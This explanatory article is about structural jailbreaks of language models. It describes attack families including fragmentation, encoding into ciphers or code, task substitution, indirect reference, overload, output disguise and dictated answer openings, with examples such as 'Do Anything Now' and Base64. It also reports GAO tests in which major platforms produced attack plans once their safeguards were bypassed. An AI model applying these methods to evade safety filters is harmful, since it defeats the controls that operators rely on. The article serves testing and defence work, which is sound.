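# Structural jailbreaks: how restructured requests get past language-model safety filters, and how to test and defend against them

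## What a structural jailbreak is and what it gets past

Companies that sell assistants built on large language models forbid them to help with certain things, such as making weapons. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its safety rules forbid. A structural jailbreak does this by changing the form, order or task type of the request, without changing the model's persona. The user may split the request up, write it in another encoding or turn it into a different kind of task, but still wants the same result. The better-known role-play jailbreak gives the model a character or a fictional setting in which its rules seem not to apply.

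Operators need to distinguish structural jailbreaks from role-play jailbreaks, because a defence against one can be useless against the other. For example, a filter that looks for the usual signs of role-play will find none in a request for a spreadsheet.

### The two barriers

Most commercial assistants have two barriers between a harmful request and an answer. The first is safety training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers typically collect judgements of good and bad responses and adjust the model until it is likely to refuse where they want it to. The same network then produces both refusals and helpful answers, without a separate set of rules.

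The second barrier is the safety filter, a separate classifier that can block inputs, outputs or both. A classifier sorts text into categories, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. An input filter checks the user's message before the model's answer goes out, and an output filter checks the answer itself. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) makes a similar distinction between safeguards built into a system and additional software that protects it. It also lists measures that the US standards agency NIST has identified, including human feedback to reinforce the safeguards, filtering of user instructions, and a second AI system that looks for attacks.

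Outside testing of OpenAI's models shows that the barriers can be separated in practice. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, "helpful-only" versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. It also gave the testers prototypes of its safeguard systems and let them read the written reasoning of its internal safety monitor models. During the tests, it switched off selected protections so that the testers could probe the parts one at a time. A defender who can do the same will learn which barrier stopped an attack and whether the other would have stopped it too.

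Adding a second barrier helps most when it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose an attack gets past the model's training one time in ten and past the filter one time in ten. If the two failures were independent, the attack would get past both one time in a hundred. But a change of form that gets a request past the filter may well get it past the training too, and the combined rate could then be close to one in ten.

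### One forbidden request in three forms

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant for readers of a murder mystery. The assistant may discuss the plot and the characters, but its instructions forbid it to reveal the ending. The shop has added two simple filters. One blocks any message in which a reader asks how the book ends or who committed the murder. The other blocks any answer with a sentence that identifies the murderer by name.

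| Version | What the user asks for | What the simple filters receive | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The name of the murderer | A plain question about the ending, which the input filter matches | The user wants the ending, and the rule forbids it |
| Role-play | The same name, from an assistant playing a gossip who keeps no secrets | The same plain question with a character wrapped around it, which the input filter can still match | The user wants the ending, and a fictional speaker does not lift the rule |
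| Restructured | A chart of which characters are free and which are in custody, chapter by chapter | A request for a chart, then a grid of names and marks, neither of which matches anything | The last row of the chart gives the ending away, so the rule covers it too |

All three versions require the model to use the ending, since it cannot fill in the last row of the chart without it. In the third version, the model may fail to connect an innocent-looking clerical task with the rule against spoilers. More generally, according to GAO, generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions or use". This is partly because of what safety training covers and partly because a simple filter reads so little of the exchange.

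The role-play request in the table looks easy to catch only because the filter searches for the question, which is still there. GAO reports that developers have programmed their systems to stop one famous role-play attack, known as "Do Anything Now", but that role-play can still succeed, particularly in combination with other techniques. A single attack may therefore belong to both kinds.

The bookshop's rule is only in the assistant's instructions, whereas a rule against helping with weapons is also trained into the model and usually backed by a dedicated filter. A restructured request that gets past the bookshop's rule therefore does not show whether the same change of form would work against a frontier model on a dangerous subject.

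It is also realistic in that many honest people would want that chart. A student who has finished the novel might ask for it in the same words as someone trying to learn the ending. A filter that checks only the request can't tell them apart, so the shop has to accept some leaks, annoy some students, or find a filter that checks more than the request.

### The measures

The standard measure of these leaks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get real help under a given attack. If a tester restructures 200 forbidden requests in the same way and the system gives real help with 30, the rate is 15%. An answer that sounds compliant but contains nothing usable is not real help, so a chart that puts the wrong character in custody would not count against the bookshop.

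Attack success rate is defined for a given attack, so a system has a separate rate for each one. A buyer learns very little from a vendor's single figure without knowing what the testers tried. The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5% and twenty attempts, that is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal, and extra attempts can take little effort. GAO describes automated attacks in which two or more AI systems rewrite a request and judge the results until some version gets through.

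The measure that matters for the annoyed students is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence wrongly flags. Even a low rate produces many false flags, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 1% will flag 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is then correct. An operator who blocks every flagged request turns away about ten thousand legitimate requests to stop 90 harmful ones. Sending every flag to a human instead would require many reviewers.

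The attack success rate and the false positive rate are only informative together, because a filter can get the first to zero by blocking everything or the second to zero by blocking nothing. Moving the filter's threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, while a better filter lowers one without raising the other.

A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The chart would be universal if it gave away the endings of most books on the shop's crime shelf, not just this one mystery. Someone planning serious harm usually needs answers to many questions, and a universal jailbreak spares them from finding a new attack for each. So if two systems both leak on 60% of test requests, the one where a single attack produced every leak is less safe than the one where each leak took its own laborious attack.

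### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, but the two usually have different attackers. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something that the operator forbids. Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys an instruction inside content it is processing. The attacker is typically whoever wrote that content, such as a web page, email or document that the assistant reads for the user, and the user is a victim.

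In the bookshop, a prompt injection might begin when a reader who has not finished the mystery asks the assistant to summarise some online reviews. A prankster has hidden a line in one of the reviews telling any AI system that reads it to announce the murderer. The assistant obeys and spoils the book for a reader who never asked for the ending. A filter on the reader's own message would not catch this, because the request is harmless and the prankster's instruction is in the review.

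Some writers use "direct prompt injection" for cases where a user's own message overrides the developer's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has insisted that the two are different problems. The distinction matters to defenders because the two need different defences. Marking outside content as untrusted and limiting what the assistant may do after reading it help against injection, but not against a user who typed the request personally.

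### The GAO's covert tests

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that investigators got forbidden help from four of the most widely used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in tests that spring. Each platform took them under 12 hours. Two produced information for an attack with explosives and two for an attack on the electrical grid. On all four, the prompts first triggered safeguards that refused the request, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators then got around them.

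*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a company founder's commentary on the report, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The investigators opened individual subscriber accounts under cover identities that suggested ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These failed on all four platforms, so a test limited to them would have passed every platform. The investigators then improvised, basing each follow-up on the system's last answer. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a result, but they got a result on each in under 12.

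GAO checked the output through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions misplaced roads in one plan and an overlooked obstacle to the view in another, but GAO still judged the information feasible. GAO acknowledged that none of the information was new, and saw the danger in how quickly the platforms combined it into a plan, within hours instead of weeks or months.

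The tests do not yield an attack success rate. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment once per platform, assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random, and did not disclose which platform produced which result. If all four platforms had a success rate of only 47%, four successes in four tries would still occur about one time in twenty. Nobody can use the results to rank the companies either. The cover identities also reveal little about the skill of the people behind them, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

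According to Mascaro, Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Such improvements are plausible, but repeating the tests would provide better evidence than the companies' assurances.

In its reply, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found three that fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. That is under 1%, yet GAO says it obtained a viable plan from the platform. Brinsa concludes that grading answers one at a time misses what they add up to over a conversation. That may be right, but three bad answers may also have been enough, or OpenAI's policy and GAO's idea of viability may measure different things. Under any of these explanations, a low share of bad responses is compatible with a serious failure.

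In its summary, GAO describes the investigators' methods only as "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". Brinsa states that GAO did not publish the techniques, and ABC News reports that the agency redacted specific results and model information to prevent misuse. The tests are therefore evidence that persistent people got past safeguards on major platforms in spring 2026, but not evidence about structural jailbreaks in particular. The only public hint at a method comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In its letter to GAO, which Mascaro quotes, the company says it could not verify GAO's findings but does not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content "by misrepresenting the purpose of a request". A tester can do that without changing the form of the request or giving the model a character to play, so if the investigators relied on it, their method may have been neither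 structural nor role-play.

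## How to recognise a structural attack and tell it from role-play

Before deciding what to fix, an operator who finds a successful jailbreak in the logs needs to know whether the request got through because of a persona or because of a change in its form. The prompt's appearance is a poor guide, because an attacker can wrap a long, colourful persona around a request that would have got through without it. It is safer to test the persona and the changed form separately.

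### A sorting procedure

1. Write one plain sentence asking for what the user was really after, and send it to the system. In the bookshop, it would ask for the murderer's name. If the system answers, nobody needed a jailbreak, and the rule itself is not working.
2. Decode a copy of anything written in a cipher or an unusual script, to see whether it contains a persona.
3. Remove any persona or story and send the rest in its original form. If it still gets past the barriers, the changed form is enough by itself.
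4. Put the persona around the plain sentence and send that. If it gets through, the role-play is enough by itself.
5. Compare the attack, without its persona, with the plain sentence. Ask what differs: the wording, notation, order, type of task, number of messages or form of the answer.

Sending the plain sentence first keeps a tester from mistakenly attributing a success to a technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise, an organised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses. Participants used no technique in 110 of the 1,364 conversations, and in seven of those they still got what they wanted.

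The early decoding step follows Damianakis and Psounis (2026), who classify prompt injections in *SoK*. Their annotators decode hidden text first because every later test depends on the decoded instruction.

Suppose a reader asks the assistant to play a gossip and fill in a chart of which characters are in custody. If the chart works without the persona, but the persona fails without the chart, the attack is structural and the persona is unnecessary. If each works alone, the shop has two weaknesses and must fix both. If they work only together, blocking either one stops this attack, though the attacker may find a replacement for the blocked part.

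Each piece needs several runs, because a model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. If the chart alone gets through 30% of the time, a single test would fail seven times in ten and wrongly suggest that the gossip was essential. Ten refusals in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so ten runs are much more reliable. Running the pieces through the safety filter alone also helps show which barrier each one got past.

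A story is hard to remove from a prompt when it also supplies the task. For example, a user might ask the assistant to complete the last page of a fictional inspector's notebook. The inspector is a fictional frame, but completing the page is a change of task, and deleting the notebook removes both. The tester can instead replace the story with something like a plain plot summary whose last line is blank. If the assistant fills in that line too, the request worked because of the completion task.

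Other attacks involve neither a character nor a changed form. A reader may claim to be the book's proofreader, who has to check the ending. This is persuasion, and it resembles the misrepresented purpose that Anthropic mentioned in its reply to GAO. Damianakis and Psounis usefully classify a persona given to the model, or a fictional world, as "scenario framing", and a role the human claims, or a real-world purpose, as "social engineering". But Sorokoletova and colleagues put research pretexts in the same family as role-play, so "role-play" figures from different papers may not cover the same attacks.

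### The main families

The differences found in the last step fall roughly into six families. For a defender, the families differ in what reaches the filter, what the model must be able to do, and what evidence remains.

Fragmentation is a reconstruction attack that changes the order of a request by scattering it in harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. A reader of the mystery might spread the words of the forbidden question through a list of invented book titles. The input filter receives a list of titles, and the model has to find the pieces, join them correctly and treat the result as a request. The signs of this attack are an instruction to combine things that have no obvious reason to be together and an answer that doesn't match any visible question. The answer may still be in plain language, so an output filter could catch it.

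Sorokoletova and colleagues trace this idea, which they also call "decomposition", to the "payload splitting" that Kang and colleagues described in 2023. The term "decomposition" can be confusing because defenders usually use it for an attack in which the user splits a harmful goal into separate requests and combines the answers themselves, so the model never has to put the whole request together.

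Translation into another notation rewrites the whole request in a cipher, a programming language, formal logic or a data format. Damianakis and Psounis attribute the weakness to a gap between what defences inspect and what the model can read. Detectors often classify only plain English, and safety training includes few encoded examples. The attack fails if the model cannot understand the encoded text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested commercial models for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, therefore uses at most one such conversion per attack, because chaining several tends to produce prompts that models cannot parse.

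How easily a defender can undo the translation depends on the notation. An operator can decode a standard cipher mechanically and run the ordinary filter on the result. Code and formal logic have no such decoder, so a person or another model has to work out what the program or formula means. Encoded text is also statistically unlike ordinary language, so a filter can flag it, but tidy code looks like ordinary code. Published examples include ArtPrompt, which used pictures made of typed characters, and an attack by Bethany and colleagues that used symbolic mathematics, both from 2024.

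The custody chart is an example of task substitution. The user asks the model to complete a document, summarise a text, write some code or fill in a table, and the model produces the forbidden information as a by-product. The input filter receives a clerical request, and the model must infer the missing content from its own knowledge. The clearest sign of substitution is that the completed document would give the user what the plain sentence asked for. An output filter can often detect this, unless the format also conceals the content, as the chart's grid of marks does. Rao and colleagues described one version in 2024, under the name "Text Completion as Instruction".

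With indirect reference, the user refers to the forbidden thing without naming it. For example, a reader might ask whom the inspector visits in prison in the epilogue. No word in that question would trigger the shop's filter, yet the model can identify the character from the plot. In other cases the reference is a pronoun such as "he" or "that", which only the earlier messages explain. A defender can expose the request by replacing each pronoun or description with what it stands for, if the log contains the whole conversation. CoSafe, a 2024 test set, consists of artificial dialogues that imitate this kind of attack.

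Overload buries the request in irrelevant material. Every forbidden word may appear in plain language, but a filter can miss them among thousands of others if it checks only part of the input or gives the whole text one score. For the attack to work, the model must still find the request and act on it. The signs are an unusually long input and an answer that ignores most of it. To check for overload, the tester deletes the irrelevant material and sends the rest again. Sorokoletova and colleagues call one form of this attack "context saturation" and cite the report on HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition that collected 600,000 adversarial prompts.

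Output obfuscation changes the form of the answer. A reader might ask for a poem about the weather whose lines begin with the letters of the murderer's name, so that the output filter receives a poem. The model has to work out the answer and disguise it at the same time, and a mistake in the disguise can leave the reader with nothing useful. The request often contains a plain instruction about the disguise, which an honest reader would have little use for, so the best evidence of this family may be in the input. An attacker has little reason to disguise the answer unless they suspect that outputs are checked, so several such requests in a row may mean that someone has noticed the output filter. Damianakis and Psounis find a milder form, demands about the format of the response, in HouYi, a prompt injection attack from 2023.

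An attacker can spread any of these changes over several messages. In the exercise Sorokoletova and colleagues describe, participants used "incremental poisoning", which introduces the problematic elements gradually, as their only technique in 36 conversations and succeeded in 12. The sign of such an attack is where the messages lead, which a filter that reads one message at a time can miss. Harm spread over many separate requests or accounts requires another kind of monitoring.

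None of these traces proves bad intent, and neither does a request for the custody chart. A system that learns to refuse the form will turn away honest users. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) consider this possibility in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. They may have been robust, failed to understand the disguise, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. An operator can tell these explanations apart by sending harmless requests in the same forms.

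### Where four schemes draw the line

These attacks go by several names. Many of them could be grouped under "logical and structural redirection", but that is not a standard label, and none of the four schemes compared below has a family by that name. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out one of the schemes in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, written for the industry consortium MLCommons. The other three come from Sorokoletova et al., Damianakis et al. and Timm et al. Where a scheme has no separate entry for a technique, the table gives the nearest fit under that scheme's definitions.

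| Technique | Sorokoletova and colleagues | Maple and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments to reassemble | Cognitive overload | Composition and ordering | Obfuscation | Core strategy |
| Cipher | Encoding and obfuscation | Encoding abuse | Obfuscation | Transformation |
| Code, logic or data format | Cognitive overload, or encoding and obfuscation | Encoding abuse | Obfuscation | Core strategy or transformation |
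| Substituted task | Cognitive overload or goal conflict | Composition and ordering | Instruction manipulation | Core strategy |
| Indirect reference | Encoding and obfuscation | Perturbation | Instruction manipulation or obfuscation | Core strategy |
| Irrelevant material | Cognitive overload | Composition and ordering | Obfuscation | Augmentation |
| Disguised output | Goal conflict | Encoding abuse | Output coercion | Augmentation |
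| Persona or fiction | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Overt carriers | Scenario framing | Augmentation or core strategy |

*Guarding the Guardrails* lists 50 strategies in seven families. Four of the families are in the table, and the others are persuasion, privilege escalation (such as telling the model that it is in a developer mode) and data poisoning (here, corrupting the conversation rather than the training data). The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the seven families (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026). Role-play fits clearly into one family, but structural techniques are spread across different ones. A mathematical disguise counts as cognitive overload and a cipher as encoding, though a filter that checks only plain English misses both for much the same reason.

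Sorokoletova and colleagues applied the scheme to the attacks from their exercise, in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. One of the nine tasks was to extract a word the model had been instructed to keep secret, much like extracting the bookshop's ending. The students succeeded in 185 of the 1,364 conversations (13.6%). Impersonation and fiction succeeded in 15.1% of the 696 conversations where they appeared, cognitive overload in 13.1% of 289, and encoding and obfuscation in 9.4% of 139.

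These rates are weak evidence that changed notation works less well than role-play. Thirteen successes in 139 tries are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 15%. The students also chose their own techniques, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with one task having a success rate of 48%. A small model may also be bad at reading ciphers, so a stronger model could be more vulnerable to them.

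A second experiment tested whether the list of techniques helps a detector. The researchers gave GPT-5, then a recent model, the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 60 (65.9%) without the list and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the list, GPT-5 caught 13 attacks it had previously missed but missed two it had previously caught. If the list made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

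But all 91 conversations were attacks, so the experiment does not give a false positive rate. A detector that simply flagged more conversations, whether or not they were attacks, would have shown the same improvement. Even with the list, GPT-5 identified on average only 26% of the technique families that human annotators had marked, compared with 22% without it. Newer models may do better. On this evidence, an operator can use such a list to help find attacks but should not rely on the model to classify them by technique.

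Damianakis and Psounis separate role-play from structure most clearly. Their scheme, PIAtlas, sorts 34 techniques into six classes. Because it covers prompt injection, it leaves out jailbreaks that don't override instructions from an operator or user. It classifies a text by the part the attacker changed while keeping the request the same. Personas, simulations, fiction and games go into scenario framing. Ciphers, fragments, irrelevant material and text rewritten as code go into obfuscation, and constraints on the answer go into output coercion. The name "structural spoofing" is misleading because it refers to imitating the tags and message formats that a system trusts, which is only a small part of what makes a jailbreak structural.

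PIAtlas also provides evidence of how attackers behave when they face a defence. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to get past the live defences of a simulated email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition ones, while scenario framing fell from 14% to 4%. This suggests that a defender who tests mainly with role-play is preparing for the wrong attacks. However, the comparison is limited because a persona may be less useful in an email than in a chat. The figures also show mainly what attackers tried, not what worked, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this and another competition succeeded.

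Timm and colleagues sort techniques by their function in an attack. Of their 67 building blocks, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone. Another 21 are augmentations, which strengthen an attack without carrying the request, for example by setting up a persona or appealing to a false authority. Seventeen are transformations, which re-encode the content or convert it to another medium, and 6 are follow-ups, fixed messages sent after the model's first reply. A complete attack has a core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million valid combinations.

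This scheme splits role-play between two categories. A persona in the system prompt is an augmentation, while a story that contains the request is a core strategy. This makes the scheme awkward for counting role-play attacks but very good for analysing the parts of an attack, because a tester can switch off each augmentation.

### Attacks that mix a persona with a changed form

The methodology paper by Maple and Tapwal, by contrast, assigns each attack it classifies to exactly one type. It divides single-message jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower types. The scheme classifies an attack with several elements by its dominant mechanism, and leaves the attack out if no mechanism is dominant. It also excludes multi-message conversations and attacks in more than one language.

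The rule makes sense because a benchmark can appear to cover more than it does if a prompt counts in two categories. If annotators disagree about labels, they will calculate different success rates from the same results. And if the categories change between releases, nobody can tell whether models have improved or the attacks have changed. Benchmark designers also choose their own attacks, so they can favor ones that clearly fit one category.

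People who attack real systems often combine techniques. In the Sapienza exercise, annotators gave most conversations several labels. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, but at most 1,254 conversations used any technique, so the average attack drew on at least 1.8 families. Role-play appeared 331 times as part of a combination. The "Do Anything Now" prompts, which join a fictional frame to instructions that conflict with the model's rules, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (about 32%). That is more than twice the overall rate, though 22 conversations are too small a sample for a reliable estimate.

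Damianakis and Psounis also report that attacks usually combine techniques, with a median of two classes and three techniques per benchmark template. But 99% of the templates have the "instruction manipulation" label, which even a plain command gets, so many of the two-class attacks are just a command plus one trick. A persona and a constraint on the answer appeared together in 75 templates, which is under 2% of the benchmark set if all 75 came from it. The reported frequency of mixed attacks therefore depends heavily on where the examples come from and what counts as a component.

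The gossip's chart shows how a one-category rule can lead an operator to fix the wrong part of an attack. The persona may take up most of the message, so an annotator could reasonably label the attack as role-play. The shop then trains its assistant to resist gossip personas, and the next reader asks for the chart without one. "Dominant" can mean the most conspicuous element or the one the attack needs to succeed, and only a removal test identifies the latter.

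Allowing several labels does not clearly make annotation unreliable either. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label their templates and quote the words supporting each label. They then compared its labels for 300 templates with those the first author had assigned without seeing the model's choices. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of labels, agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The class figure is inflated because nearly every template has the command label, and outside annotators might agree less because the first author knew the scheme unusually well. Still, the result suggests that annotation can be consistent when several labels are allowed.

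A different solution is to give mixtures their own category. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit, and adds a fourth group, "mixed attacks", for those that combine techniques from at least two of the other groups. This keeps mixtures out of the other groups, but the label doesn't show which techniques an attack combines. If most attacks on a system are mixed, most of its incidents will fall into the least informative category.

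The one-category rule is reasonable for a benchmark as long as readers remember what it leaves out. In the October benchmark from Maple and colleagues, the highest average success rates were for role-play and templates and for wrappers and data schemas, so a defender needs to guard against both kinds of attack. But the benchmark used only twelve attacks to cover eight categories, and reported results for eleven of them. Each category's rate is therefore based on one or a few attacks, and it says little about how the category performs in combination with another.

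An incident log should instead record every element and what happened when the tester removed it. Timm and colleagues do something similar on a large scale. They compare the success rates of randomly assembled attacks with and without a given element, and find that some elements add nothing or even lower the success rate. For the gossip's chart, the log might record that the persona was present but unnecessary, that the change of task got the request past the input filter and the model's training, and that the grid of marks got the answer past the output filter.

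## Why a changed form gets through

A removal test can show which part of an attack got a request past the model, but not why safety training failed to stop it. *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposes two causes, and much later work starts from them. Under competing objectives, the model has learned to refuse the request, but the prompt pushes it more strongly towards complying. Under mismatched generalisation, the model can understand and carry out the request, but its safety training does not extend to requests in that form.

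### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict. Suppose a reader tells the bookshop's assistant to begin its answer with a cheerful promise to help, and then asks who the murderer is. The opening is harmless, so the model writes it. A refusal would now be an odd continuation, because people rarely promise to help and then decline.

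Wei and colleagues tried this kind of attack on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. Dictating the opening of the answer worked on seven of them, but on only two when the researchers replaced that opening with a plain greeting. A second attack, which restricted the answer's wording to rule out the usual refusals, worked on eight requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the restrictions. The first difference is small for a sample of this size, but the second is hard to attribute to chance.

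The conflict is already present in the training objective. For InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, the objective has roughly this form:

objective = reward from human preferences − β × distance from the original model + γ × fit to ordinary text

The weights β and γ set how much the last two terms count. A refusal can earn a high reward and still score poorly on those terms if it is an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data will not remove this trade-off, because it is part of the training objective.

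### Mismatched generalisation

A model learns most of its abilities in pretraining, by predicting a huge and varied body of text. Safety training uses far less data, most of it in ordinary language. The model may therefore learn ciphers, programming languages and table formats without ever seeing a refusal in any of them. The bookshop's assistant can fill in a custody chart, but its training may never have shown it that a chart can contain spoilers.

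Wei and colleagues' clearest example uses Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters and digits. When they encoded both the request and the answer, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for just 3%, but only because it was less capable than GPT-4. Its reply was unclear in 91% of cases, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

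If that is right, a more capable model can be easier to attack by changing a request's form. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which an attack that disguises requests as code succeeded 35% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and 69% on the 70-billion-parameter version. One attack on one pair of models does not establish a trend, and a developer can extend safety training as abilities grow. But an operator who moves to a stronger model should not assume that the old test results still hold.

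A filter that runs on a weaker model than the assistant has the same problem, so Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Which cause fits which attack

Competing objectives explain role-play attacks better than mismatched generalisation does. A persona prompt usually leaves the forbidden request in plain language, which safety training covers, but adds instructions that conflict with that training. Wei and colleagues explain "Do Anything Now" this way, because the prompt gives dense instructions for playing a character and dictates how each answer begins. Structural attacks fit mismatched generalisation better because they move the request into a form that safety training barely covers or doesn't cover at all.

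*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* maps the two causes to regions of a model's training data. The largest region is the pretraining data, which contains the examples of helpful and harmful responses that developers use for alignment. Competing objectives arise where the helpful and harmful examples overlap, and mismatched generalisation arises in the text that neither set covers. Personas and persuasion fall under the first cause, while ciphers, rare languages and pictures made of typed characters fall under the second. The taxonomy adds a third weakness, a lack of robustness, for harmful requests that the training covers too thinly, where a typo or a meaningless string of characters can make the model answer.

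Claude v1.3 provides the best behavioural evidence that the causes are separate. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play. These are the success rates on the 32 requests:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Sensitive phrases split into pieces | 34% | 59% |
| Many irrelevant requests around the real one | 44% | 47% |

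Claude's defense against the persona gave no visible protection against the other three. Wei and colleagues state that every role-play attack on Claude failed, although their results include a "developer mode" prompt that succeeded 9% of the time. Claude also refused a harmless control question inside the role-play prompts, so it had partly learned to refuse the form itself. Both models are long out of date, and the rates can't be applied to current ones.

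The causes and attack types don't match in several cases. Dictating the opening of an answer is structural, because it changes the answer's form and needs no persona, but it works through competing objectives. The custody chart probably involves both causes, since a chart is an unfamiliar format for a spoiler and a nearly complete one also encourages the model to finish it.

Even the Base64 attack works for more than one reason. On GPT-4, encoding both the request and the answer worked 34% of the time, compared with 9% for encoding only the request and 6% for encoding only the answer. If the attack worked only because the input was unfamiliar, encoding the answer too should have added little. Wei and colleagues infer that the first words of an answer steer the model towards or away from refusing. Prompts that dictate the answer's opening words would exploit the same effect.

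The two schemes also classify some attacks differently. Wei and colleagues class replacing sensitive words with synonyms as mismatched generalisation, while the taxonomy puts it under robustness. When a user asks the model to begin its answer in a particular way, Wei and colleagues class the attack as competing objectives. When an attacker can write that opening directly into the answer, the taxonomy classes the attack as mismatched generalisation. The two cases are much the same for the model, but an operator can prevent people from writing directly into the answer and cannot stop users from asking for an opening.

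*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that attack techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the combination falls outside its safety training.

This sorting is based only on how models behaved. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude and describe their confirmation as indirect. Researchers can look more directly at what happens inside open-weight models.

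### How researchers find a harmfulness direction

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it represents every token as an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation at the same layer and position each time. They then compute

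v = (mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts) ÷ length of that difference

For a new prompt with activation h, the score is the projection h · v, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A high score means the activation lies towards the harmful side.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. Two requests for the ending of the mystery produce (5, 4) and (7, 6), with a mean of (6, 5). Two ordinary questions about the book produce (2, 2) and (4, 0), with a mean of (3, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

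| Request | Activation | Projection onto v |
|---|---|---|
| First request for the ending | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| Second request for the ending | (7, 6) | 9.0 |
| First ordinary question | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Second ordinary question | (4, 0) | 2.4 |
| Request for the name, with the gossip persona | (6, 4) | 6.8 |
| Request for the custody chart | (9, −3) | 3.0 |

The mean projections of the two groups are 7.6 and 2.6, so a detector might set its threshold halfway between them, at 5.1. That threshold would catch the gossip but miss the chart. Yet the chart's activation is more than five units from those of all four original requests. The projection measures movement along only one line, so a prompt can score like a harmless one while being unlike any harmless prompt the researchers used.

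The refusal direction is calculated the same way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from a model's activity nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activity and the behaviour changed as a result.

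Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that it matters which token researchers read a model's activations from. According to Chua and colleagues, who build on that work, the harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction comes from the tokens just after it, which mark the end of the user's turn. Researchers can therefore check separately whether the model represents the request as harmful and whether it is likely to refuse.

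The names of these directions are interpretations. Chua and colleagues used 300 prompts from AdvBench, a list of blunt harmful instructions, and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The two sets differ in style, subject and harm, so a difference of means reflects all three.

### What three attacks did to the signals

Chua and colleagues measured three attacks: "Do Anything Now" (DAN) for personas, PAIR for rewording and CodeAttack for requests disguised as code. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27, near the end of the model, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most distinct.

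| Input | Harmfulness signal at the prompt | Refusal signal at the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |
| DAN | High | Suppressed | High |
| PAIR | Below the harmless level | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Weaker, but distinct from harmless requests |

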